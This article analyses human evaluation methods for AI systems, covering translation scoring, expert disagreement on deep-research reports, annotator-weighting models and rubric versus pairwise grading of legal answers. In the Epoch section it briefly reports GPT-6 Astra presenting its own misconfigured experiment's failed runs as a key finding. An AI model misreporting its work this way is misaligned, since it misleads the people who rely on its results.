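Ten systems make 45 pairs, so comparing them two at a time soon becomes expensive. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESA to show several translations of a document together. It also has annotators score in steps of 5, using written descriptions of what the scores mean. Because every translation gets its own score, an evaluator can rank the systems by average score without a Bradley–Terry model.

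In the main experiment, professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of each of 97 English segments, nine by machines and one by a human. The translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between annotators, in points | Ranking stability | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 | 1.9 |
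| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 | 1.6 |

Showing annotators three translations at once instead of one cut annotation time by 31%, probably in large part because they read the source only once for all three. Disagreement, the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation, fell by 3 points. The 99% intervals do not overlap, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But seeing three translations at once did not make annotators more consistent with themselves when they scored the same translation twice.

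Stability, the rank correlation between a ranking based on part of the data and one based on all of it, rises only from 0.802 to 0.813. This means that, on average, about 4.2 of the 45 pairs of systems are in the wrong order instead of 4.5.

Lower disagreement may have helped so little because the differences between systems shrank about as much. The gap between the best and worst systems' average scores fell from 22.4 points to 18.7, or by 17%, while disagreement fell by 15%. Zouhar and colleagues treat the smaller differences between scores as a sign of consistency, but smaller differences also make systems harder to tell apart.

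Annotators also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on screen. Zouhar and colleagues had expected more marks, because they thought finding a mistake in one translation would help annotators find mistakes in the others. Annotators may have skipped trivial complaints, as Song's translators did in Chinese–English, or they may have missed real errors because their attention was divided. Planting false text in some translations, as Kocmi and colleagues did when testing ESA, would help distinguish these explanations.

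Some improvement came from new guidelines and a new scale. The 77.8-second baseline already used both, so it does not represent ordinary ESA. In a smaller experiment with different annotators, who saw one translation at a time, these changes lowered disagreement from 15.9 points to 13.4. That drop was nearly as large as the one from showing three translations, but annotators took 11% longer and the ranking was no more stable.

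### When a stronger translation is next to a weaker one

A translation may look worse beside a very good one. Zouhar and colleagues could measure this because each system's translations appeared beside different neighbours on different screens. A stronger neighbour lowered a translation's score by about 0.5 points on average. With three translations on screen, the drop was 0.6 points when they classified screens by the best neighbour and 1.4 when they used the neighbours' average score.

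An effect of that size matters only between systems with close scores. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Algharb, a system built for translation, by 0.6 points when annotators saw three translations at a time. Choosing the neighbours at random removes most of the bias, because every system then appears beside both strong and weak ones. A little bias remains because the best system never appears beside itself, which slightly exaggerates its lead but should not change the ranking.

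Other evidence suggests that neighbouring translations have a small effect on a translation's score. GPT-4 appeared in two of Song's English–German pairs, beside different translations, and its average side-by-side MQM score was almost the same in both. Zouhar and colleagues found little effect from a translation's position on the screen or from how similar its neighbours were.

The human translation came fifth when annotators saw each translation alone and third when they saw three or four together. In WMT's own 2025 evaluation, which used ordinary ESA and a wider range of texts, the human translation came first for English–Japanese. Part of the difference may come from the annotators and the texts, so we can't tell from these results which rank is right.

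### Choosing texts on which systems differ

Easy texts produce ties and top scores whichever method annotators use. Suppose systems A and B translate 80% of texts equally well, and A scores 5 points higher on average on the other 20%, where the difference has a standard deviation of 15. To detect A's lead with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 385 randomly chosen texts. If the evaluator could identify that 20% in advance, 71 texts from it would be enough.

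Boubdir and colleagues tried this with language models in *Which Prompts Make the Difference?* (2023). They ranked prompts by automatic measures of how much two models' outputs differed, and gave annotators the highest-ranked prompts first. Among the top fifth of prompts, ties were up to 54% less common than in a random sample. At best, that would cut a 30% tie rate to 14%. An evaluator who needs 4,900 decisive votes would then collect about 5,700 comparisons instead of 7,000.

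WMT began selecting for difficulty in 2025. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe two stages:

1. **Difficulty sampling.** A program that predicts translation quality from the source text alone scored every paragraph. The organisers averaged the scores for each document, kept the most difficult documents and removed garbled ones by hand.
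2. **Diversity sampling.** From the resulting test set, they gave annotators the half on which the systems' translations differed most in wording.

They applied the first stage to news, social media posts and speech, but not to fiction, because they had too few works to select from. In translations from English into eleven languages (leaving out Maasai, where every system scored below 10), the top score averaged 94.5 for fiction, 89.0 for social media, 87.5 for news and 82.8 for speech. Fiction would be expected to score highest if selection made the other texts harder, but the genres also differ in other ways. The speech transcripts contained recognition errors, and annotators who look for errors may give high marks to fiction that is correct but dull.

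Scores for English–Russian also spread out. In the 2024 annotations that Popov and colleagues re-examined, seven of the eight translations were within 4.9 points of one another. In 2025, the top seven translations spanned 10.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly ahead of all others. But different annotators judged different systems, and they took an average of 68 seconds per segment, up from 23. The harder texts may therefore account for only part of the change.

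Lower scores do not guarantee clearer rankings. For English–Italian, four systems scored between 78.7 and 79.4, and the evaluation could not separate them even though all were more than 20 points below the maximum. For English–Ukrainian, thirteen translations were within 5 points of one another, and the leader scored 90.3. The two English–Ukrainian annotators spent an average of 23 seconds on segments of about 100 words, which may have been too little time to find errors even in difficult texts.

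A translation researcher who checked the official English–Serbian annotations found that annotators had failed to mark nonexistent words in the translations, and then re-annotated 40 documents. Claude 4, which had ranked fifth, and an online service, which had ranked fourth, did notably worse the second time. One person's judgement of 40 documents cannot replace the official ranking, but careful annotators are clearly still needed when the texts are harder.

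### A ranking for hard texts only

Testing only on hard texts also changes what the ranking measures. Suppose model A scores 80 on hard texts and 95 on easy ones, while model B scores 74 and 96. A is 6 points ahead on a test of hard texts. But if only a tenth of a company's texts are hard, A averages 93.5 and B averages 93.8, so B is the better choice for that company.

An evaluator can guard against this by also judging a random sample of ordinary texts and weighting the two sets by how common each kind of text is in practice. The extra annotation reduces the saving. For a company that translates patents or court records, the hard texts may matter most, and a small loss on easy ones may be acceptable.

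### Giving the leading systems more judgements

Evaluators can also save effort by collecting fewer judgements on weak systems. In its 2025 evaluation, WMT used automatic metrics to choose which systems human annotators would judge, usually about 18 per language pair. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on these metrics in all but one language pair, but human annotators placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of 16 pairs and generally ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT lower. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT scored well partly because its developers had used similar metrics in training. Selecting systems with such biased metrics might also exclude a good one before humans evaluate it.

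For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and to control the cost with dynamic sampling, which uses the judgements so far to decide which systems to judge next. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) describe several versions in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*. In one, annotators first judge all systems on the same few texts. After that, each system's chance of selection is inversely proportional to its current rank.

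With ten systems, the top system receives 34% of the later judgements, the second 17% and the last 3.4%, instead of 10% each. If all scores vary equally, the margin of error is about a third smaller than with equal allocation for the gap between first and second place, but about two thirds larger for the gap between ninth and tenth. In simulations with translation data, dynamic allocation gave better rankings of the top systems.

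Allocating judgements by rank wastes effort when the leader is far ahead, because more judgements add little certainty about first place. Zouhar and colleagues therefore propose another version, which estimates how likely each pair of systems is to be in the wrong order and selects the system for which one more judgement would help most.

Dynamic sampling can conflict with choosing hard texts. Suppose two equally good systems each score 80 on the hardest 100 texts and 90 on the next 300. If annotators judge the first system on all 400 texts and the second on only the hardest 100, the averages are 87.5 and 80. To correct for this, Zouhar and colleagues model each score as

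score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + noise

where harder texts have lower difficulty values. They use the fitted model to predict the missing scores, and in this example both systems would then average 87.5. But the model assumes that a hard text lowers every system's score by the same amount. If hard texts hurt weaker systems more, a system that annotators judged only on hard texts would look worse than it is.

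Machine Translate's *WMT26* page shows the 2026 conference programme, which lists the campaign's report with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The subtitle indicates that the organisers combined dynamic sampling with showing several translations at once.

Combining the methods could increase the bias from stronger neighbours. If annotators see leading systems more often and on the same screens, those systems will more often appear beside strong translations and lose a fraction of a point or more. A system just outside the leading group would have weaker neighbours and could gain on the leaders. Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing leading and weaker systems on each screen, although this requires some of the judgements that dynamic sampling is meant to save.

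## Research reports: why experts disagree about which is better

Unlike a translation, a long research report has no source text that annotators can check it against, and readers may want different things from it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare reports from six deep-research systems, which are AI systems that search for sources and write a report with citations in answer to a question. When two experts judged the same pair of reports, they agreed only 55.0% of the time.

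Experts can disagree about which report is better because they make mistakes or because they value different things. Collecting more votes can average out random mistakes, but it will not resolve differences in what experts value.

### Six systems and five experts

Hwang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics. For each of 200 computer-science questions, an expert read reports from three of the six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. The three reports on each question yield three pairwise comparisons, 600 in total, and two experts judged every comparison.

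In smaller studies, the experts also judged parts of each report separately. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. Judging three reports this way took about 90 minutes.

The researchers wanted to know how well human preferences can test an automatic benchmark. Their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, uses an LLM judge to score relevance, coverage and two aspects of citation quality, then averages the four scores.

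### When only one expert calls a tie

The 55.0% figure counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs earn half credit. But even if all the remaining 45% of pairs were of this kind, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

The 82.9% would make sense if pairs in which only one expert called a tie had earned full credit. Those pairs would then make up 27.9% of the total, and the experts would have picked opposite winners in 17.1%. Most of their disagreements would have been about whether either report was better, rather than which one.

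How an evaluator counts ties matters most when systems are close in quality, because one annotator is then more likely to call a tie where another has a narrow preference. The table shows how often two annotators would agree if they judged independently and each verdict was as likely from one as from the other.

| Chance of choosing A, a tie or B | No credit for one tie | Half credit | Full credit |
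|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 75% | 84% |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 34% | 56% | 79% |

If cases where one annotator saw a winner and the other did not get no credit, agreement is about twice as high for the unequal systems as for the close ones. If they get full credit, the gap is only 5 points, because such cases make up nearly half of the verdicts on the close systems.

More generous rules also raise the rate of agreement expected by chance. Two people choosing among A, B and a tie with equal probability would agree 33% of the time with no credit and 78% with full credit. So 82.9% agreement may be less impressive than 55.0%.

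Hwang and colleagues list three similar studies with agreement rates of 68% to 84%. They attribute the difference from their own result partly to how each study treated ties and partly to which systems it compared.

### Agreement on close and distant systems

To test whether closeness in quality affects agreement, Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for smaller sets of systems, which they chose using the experts' overall ranking. The three clearly different systems were the institute's own ScholarQA (ranked first), OpenAI's Deep Research (third) and Perplexity (last).

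| Systems compared | Agreement between two experts | Agreement between expert and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three clearly different | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| First and last | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Top three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Top two | 55.3% | 43.4% |

As expected, experts agreed more when the systems were further apart in quality. But they agreed about as often on the top two or three systems as on all six. Hwang and colleagues point out that the six already included several systems of similar quality, which kept overall agreement low.

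A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently prefers A's report with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)²

Agreement is 50% when A wins 50% of the time, 52% when A wins 60%, 58% when A wins 70%, and 82% when A wins 90%. Because the formula squares A's lead, agreement falls quickly as a large lead shrinks, then hardly changes as the lead approaches zero. An evaluator could not use agreement to distinguish a 52% win rate from a 60% one.

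The samples were also small. If every pair of systems appeared equally often, each pair had about 40 comparisons. The 18-point difference between how often experts agreed about the top two systems and how often they agreed about the first and last would then have a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could explain it. Choosing the sets after seeing the experts' preferences may also have exaggerated the effect, since a system can finish far ahead of another partly because two experts happened to agree.

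The benchmark agreed with individual experts about the first and last systems more often than the experts agreed with each other, but this does not mean it judged each report better. If 83.7% of experts' verdicts favoured ScholarQA over Perplexity, a program that always chose ScholarQA without reading anything would agree with the experts 83.7% of the time. By the formula above, two experts would agree with each other 72.7% of the time, close to the actual 73.1%.

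### Ranking systems, reports and single criteria

The rank correlation between the benchmark's scores and the experts' preferences was 0.40 for whole systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Averaging over many reports partly cancels out random errors, just as averaging over many votes does.

Consistent errors don't cancel out. The benchmark ranked one system, Elicit, second, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format to prevent bias towards any system's style, which they suggest may have made Elicit's reports less appealing. Without Elicit, the correlation for systems rose to 0.70, but they excluded it only after noticing the disagreement. With only six systems, a correlation of 0.40 could easily arise by chance, so the study is weak evidence that preferences can validate even a system ranking.

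An overall preference is even less informative about a single criterion. Someone may choose a report for its thorough coverage despite its poor citations, and the vote doesn't record why. In the smaller studies, four experts judged reports on 20 questions they had chosen as close to their expertise, and all five judged reports on 25 questions they had written themselves. The benchmark's score for each criterion usually matched the experts' separate judgements of that criterion better than it matched their overall preferences.

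| Benchmark's criterion | Chosen questions: overall preference | Chosen questions: separate judgement | Own questions: overall preference | Own questions: separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of passages | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether cited sources are relevant to the claim | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Whether sources fully support the claim | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

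The improvement was largest for coverage, at 33 to 35 points. Asking separately made almost no difference for the relevance of cited sources, perhaps because the experts and the benchmark often checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 other researchers judged 80 claims that the benchmark had also judged. They agreed with the benchmark 75% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and 69% of the time on whether the claim had full support.

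### Mistakes or different priorities

Hwang and colleagues also compared each expert's overall preferences with the same expert's judgements of the separate criteria, and found that no single criterion predicted everyone's preferences. One expert's preferences were most closely linked to relevance and coverage. Another gave much more weight to relevance and to whether sources fully supported the claims.

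The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from experts having different ideas of what makes a good report. This is plausible, but in these smaller studies each expert judged at most ten questions, and the questions mostly differed between experts. Some of the apparent differences in priorities may be due to chance or to which questions each expert judged. An expert who saw several badly sourced reports might seem to care more about citations than one who saw none.

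A better test would have each expert judge some of the same pairs again later, without a reminder of the first verdict. The table shows why one verdict per person is not enough. In the first row, all annotators have the same priorities but make random mistakes. In the second, all annotators are perfectly consistent, but the priorities of 70% favour A and those of the other 30% favour B.

| Source of disagreement | A's win rate | Agreement between two annotators | One annotator's agreement on a second reading |
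|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Different priorities | 70% | 58% | 100% |

Both cases produce the same win rate and the same agreement between annotators. Only the second reading distinguishes them. Real annotators will usually fall somewhere between the two. If the evaluator finds that annotators disagree mostly because of random mistakes, the majority judgment of several annotators will be more accurate than one annotator's. If they disagree mostly because they have different priorities, the majority judgment shows which priorities are more common among those annotators.

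An expert who misunderstands a topic may make the same mistake twice, which would look like a stable preference. Asking for reasons can help. Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the LLM judge about whether a passage was relevant, along with the judge's explanation when available. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective.

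The experts kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. They switched to the judge's verdict more often on questions they had chosen, which suggests that they had overlooked something, and more often called the difference subjective on questions they had written. But some may have switched because the judge's explanation sounded convincing, not because it was right. The researchers selected the questions with the largest disagreements, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary judgements.

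Greater expertise did not clearly increase agreement with the benchmark. The benchmark's overall scores matched the experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons on chosen questions and 57.3% on the experts' own questions. Hwang and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a sign that an LLM judge is more like a general researcher than a specialist. However, the difference is less than one standard error, and the second study also replaced one of the systems and added an expert.

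### How opposite priorities produce a tie

Two very different models can finish level if people want opposite things from them. Suppose model A's sources support 95% of its claims, but its reports cover only 60% of the important points. Model B covers 95% of the points, but its sources support only 60% of its claims. Half the voters care mainly about citations and choose A 90% of the time. The other half care mainly about coverage and choose B 90% of the time. A's overall win rate is

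0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Neither model will have a real lead, however many votes the evaluator collects. Two random voters will agree half the time, as they would if everyone were tossing a coin. But two voters who share priorities will agree 82% of the time, and two with opposite priorities will agree 18% of the time. Within either group, about a dozen votes would usually be enough to identify the preferred model.

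The overall result depends on who votes. If 60% of voters care mainly about citations, A wins 58% of the time and leads by 56 Elo points. If only 40% do, B leads by the same amount, even though neither the models nor anyone's opinion of them has changed. An evaluator who asks voters what they need from a report, or infers it from a few test questions, can publish a separate ranking for each group.

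### Giving annotators different weights

A majority vote counts every annotator equally and discards the size of the majority. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and keeps the remaining uncertainty. It builds on work going back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who used patterns of disagreement to infer each item's correct label.

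STABLEVAL assumes that each answer has a true but unknown level of quality, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The software then works as follows:

1. Start with the majority verdict on each answer.
2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each verdict at each level of quality. A strict annotator, for example, may often call correct answers partly correct.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer belongs to each level.
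4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Give each answer its expected credit, and average the credits for each system.

Take an answer that is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone judges it. An annotator who is right 90% of the time calls it good, and two who are right 60% of the time call it bad. The majority verdict is bad, which earns no credit. Weighing the annotators by reliability gives the opposite result:

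P(good) = (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8

The answer gets 0.8 of a point. If one of the less reliable annotators changed their vote to "good", its credit would rise to 0.9, whereas the majority verdict would jump from 0 to 1. Smaller jumps make one person's vote less likely to swap the ranking of two close systems.

Bonagiri and colleagues measure stability as the average rank correlation between the ranking from all annotators and the rankings from random subsets of them. They argue that a majority vote cannot be perfectly stable if even one answer is decided by a single vote. Their proof also assumes that the gap between two systems is small enough for a few changed verdicts to reverse their order, so the problem mainly affects closely matched systems.

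They also prove that STABLEVAL's rankings become perfectly stable as the number of answers grows without limit, if its assumptions hold and no two systems are exactly equal. Ranking nearly equal systems stably could still require a great many answers.

In simulations, majority voting became less accurate and less stable as annotators became more varied or deliberately gave bad verdicts, and STABLEVAL was less affected. Bonagiri and colleagues report that STABLEVAL also produced more stable rankings on real data. Two of the four real datasets contained only two systems each, so each ranking involved a single comparison. MT-Bench, the dataset most relevant to chatbots, contained 6,712 expert judgements of six models by 65 annotators.

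The method handles different error rates better than different priorities, because it assumes that every answer has one true level of quality. In the example with models A and B, suppose 60% of annotators put citations first. The software may treat their view as correct and the other 40% as usually wrong. If the 40% reliably prefer the answers it rates as worse, it can even count their approval as evidence against an answer. The ranking might then be very stable but leave out what a large minority wants.

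### Grading against one organisation's standard

A rubric can reduce this disagreement by specifying in advance what counts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. People graded the work tasks by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

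*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% in an earlier round of tests means the model's work met 65% of the rubric items on which Epoch would judge an employee. The model may not have done 65% of the job, because the items it missed may be the hardest. Hong, Burnham and Bye would reject or send back work with that score.

In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone comparing two well-written reports might prefer the one with the striking finding, whereas a grader who checks the set-up is more likely to notice the mistake.

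Models that nearly tie on the index can also score about the same on graded work. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an undated analysis of the earlier models by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Claude Fable 5.1 led on software benchmarks, 167 to 164. Both models scored 65% in the October tests by Hong and colleagues.

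That round was also small, with 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research, and one attempt per model at each task (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, a 17-point gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. This would be reasonable evidence that one model was better at such tasks, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

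Epoch's rubric also reflects what Epoch needs. An organisation that cared more about speed or visual design might weight the items differently and find a different gap between the models. The two models were tied on benchmarks, not in preference votes, so the result does not show that hand grading detects differences that voters miss. Voters who compared the same work might also have clearly preferred Claude Fable 5.2.

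## Legal work: comparisons that outperformed detailed rubrics

Graders using a rubric focus on particular points and can have no way to record a difference that any reader would notice. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge answers to the same legal tasks with detailed rubrics and with simple comparisons. The comparisons came much closer to the intended order of quality and took less than half the time. Their dataset, JudgmentBench, is the main evidence that more detail doesn't always separate answers better, although its longer answers were nearly always the ones meant to be better.

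### The same tasks, judged in two ways

The 30 tasks came from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Sixteen involved business transactions, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase, and fourteen involved litigation, such as finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. Graders awarded points for substance, structure and style, and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

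The researchers had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers at three levels so that there would be a known order to recover. Their instructions asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity.

The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

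| | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements favouring the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" after pooling | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" after pooling | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" after pooling | 57% | 97% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

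The large gap between the rank correlations comes from a difference of 12.7 percentage points in the accuracy of individual judgements. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the better level, the majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore turns a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The pooled rubric scores did not order any pair of levels significantly better than chance.

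The time saved depends on how many answers there are to judge. Three answers make three pairs, so a lawyer needs about 6 minutes to compare them and 14 to score them with the rubric. Ten answers make 45 pairs, which would take 86 minutes to compare at the same pace, while scoring the ten answers would take 47. The two methods take the same time at about six answers, unless the evaluator compares only some of the pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model.

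### How two unequal answers can both score nine

Suppose a company wants to end its lease early and asks for advice. A lawyer marks two answers against a ten-item checklist, with one point per item:

| Checklist item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7. Gives the clause, notice period, deadline, address for notices, form of notice, rent due and exit fee | 7 | 7 |
| 8. Says the premises must be empty on the last day | 1 | 1 |
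| 9. Recommends a date for sending the notice | 1 | 1 |
| 10. Ends with a summary table | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Answer A also points out that the client plans to leave heavy machinery behind, which would break the condition in item 8 and keep the lease in force. A lawyer comparing the answers would probably choose A for that reason alone. An eleventh item about the machinery would separate the two scores, but the checklist's author would have had to think of it.

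In JudgmentBench, answers of different quality levels received the same points on about three quarters of the criteria. An excellent answer scored higher than an intermediate one on 14.1% of criteria and lower on 10.5%. With 13 criteria, about the study's average, the excellent answer would on average score higher on 1.8, lower on 1.4 and the same on 9.8.

The lawyers' total scores covered the whole available range, so this was not an ordinary ceiling effect. Two answers also tie on a criterion when both fail it. Some of the variation in totals came from the graders, since lawyers who scored the same answer agreed only moderately (a reliability coefficient of 0.44).

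The rubrics also concentrated on completeness. Of 84 criteria in five sampled rubrics, 67 matched one of the six qualities in the instructions, and most of those 67 concerned completeness. An answer can often satisfy a completeness criterion by mentioning an issue, even if the analysis is shallow.

Deductions caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 did the grading. Excellent answers earned more positive points than intermediate ones, 10.3 against 9.4, but lost more in deductions, 3.0 against 1.9, so their net score was slightly lower. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%. It made little difference for the lawyers' scores.

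### When the weaker answer was longer

The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, so they did not simply pick the longer answer. But a partial preference for length could still explain much of their success.

To test this, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept each excellent answer but had the model write a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent answer by as much as the old version had been shorter. Preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

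If length helps an answer as much when it is longer as it hurts when it is shorter, the two results are

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

where L is the part of the advantage that goes with length and Q is the rest. Solving gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original advantage goes with length. At equal length, the excellent answer would win about 57% of the time. The 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the remaining advantage could be very small.

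That 57% is slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Length may have affected the rubric scores too, and the lawyers did not score the lengthened answers with rubrics. The 66% also does not measure bias alone, because a longer legal answer may cover more exceptions, and the model may have improved the weaker answers when it lengthened them.

### How close the three levels were

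The researchers wanted quality levels that were hard to tell apart. With other ways of varying quality, an LLM judge had picked the intended winner up to 90% of the time. With the method they chose, GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good answers to intermediate ones in 67.

A 66.9% win rate corresponds to a lead of 122 Elo points. Leading models are much closer than that, with 26 points between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026. Detecting a 26-point lead between one pair of models takes about 1,430 decisive comparisons, nearly as many as the whole study collected.

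Competing models may also differ in ways that rubrics capture better. For example, one may miss a filing deadline that the other mentions. JudgmentBench used a single model, which had the same knowledge at every level. The six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas competing models usually have mixed strengths. Yang and colleagues tried answers with mixed strengths, but only GPT-5.4 judged them. It favoured the answer with the higher average level in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric scorings.

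The intended levels also may not have matched lawyers' own idea of quality very well. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may have liked shorter advice. The results also came from only one set of rubrics, and better ones might have helped more.

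### Criteria that every answer meets

As models improve, more of their answers meet any fixed criterion. A criterion is saturated when every answer passes it, since it then adds the same points to every score. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe an automatic way to write rubrics that avoids this. They measure each criterion by its edge:

edge = pass rate of a stronger model's answers − pass rate of a weaker model's answers

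The edge is zero if both models always pass, and negative if the weaker model passes more often, in which case the criterion may be rewarding the wrong thing. If we treat every criterion as pass or fail, JudgmentBench's criteria had an average edge of about 0.04 between excellent and intermediate answers (14.1% minus 10.5%).

The method also includes a step to find missing criteria. One model writes an answer that meets every item on the rubric, and a reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists what a good answer would still need. Those omissions become new criteria. In the lease example, this might have produced an item about the machinery.

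The resulting scores agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% better than the best other method's scores did. This is useful where experts' rubrics work well, but it would not fix the problem in JudgmentBench, where experts wrote the rubrics that failed to separate the levels.

Another remedy is to split a saturated criterion into finer ones. For example, "mentions side effects" might become "names the most dangerous side effect" and "says when to seek help". In *RuACT* (2026), a study of training models with rubrics, this raised the average contrast between answers to medical questions from 0.053 to 0.365. But a language model did the scoring, so experts might not consider the extra distinctions important.

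Rewording a rubric will not always help to separate models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) distinguishes ceilings caused by a rubric from those caused by models behaving alike. A new role-play rubric widened the gap between two models from 26% to 30% of the scale. The raw gap became 2.3 times as large, but mostly because the scale had changed from 1–5 to 1–10. The models did not differ on another kind of behaviour, and new criteria could not create a difference.

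Avoiding saturation does not guarantee a clear ranking either. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, answers rarely satisfied a whole rubric. Even with 718 tasks, the scores separated only 11 of the 24 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 25 models.

### Earlier contests between methods

Researchers had already compared ratings, comparisons and detailed labels on much weaker systems. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tried five methods on three pairs of similar chatbots. Each pair consisted of BlenderBot and an altered version that they expected to be worse. The table shows how often each method favoured BlenderBot when crowd workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to.

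| Method | Against a version with shorter replies | Against a smaller version | Against a version not trained on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations each chatbot had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply on its own | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate a whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 58% | 60% | 71% |

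No method was best for all three pairs. Comparing replies turn by turn worked best against the version without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. Ratings did slightly better than the other methods against the smaller version, but their 60% is not clearly better than the 56% from comparing conversations, because with about 68 ratings per chatbot it has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

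Comparisons had their largest advantage where the chatbots differed only in the length of their replies. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing two conversations side by side makes a difference in length more obvious. It may have had the same effect on the lawyers. If people have good reasons for liking longer replies, comparison is the more sensitive method here, but if their reasons are poor, it magnifies a bias.

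In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) found more benefit in detailed evaluation. Their method, ABC-Eval, has annotators answer 16 yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply, such as whether it states a false fact or contradicts an earlier reply. They compared it with ratings and pairwise comparisons on eight qualities, using conversations with four chatbots. The table shows how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed significantly.

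| Method | Average across labels | Range across labels | Overall quality | Median time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | 3.3 | 0–6 | – | 15.2 minutes |
| Rating each reply | 3.3 | 1–5 | 4 | 19.9 minutes |
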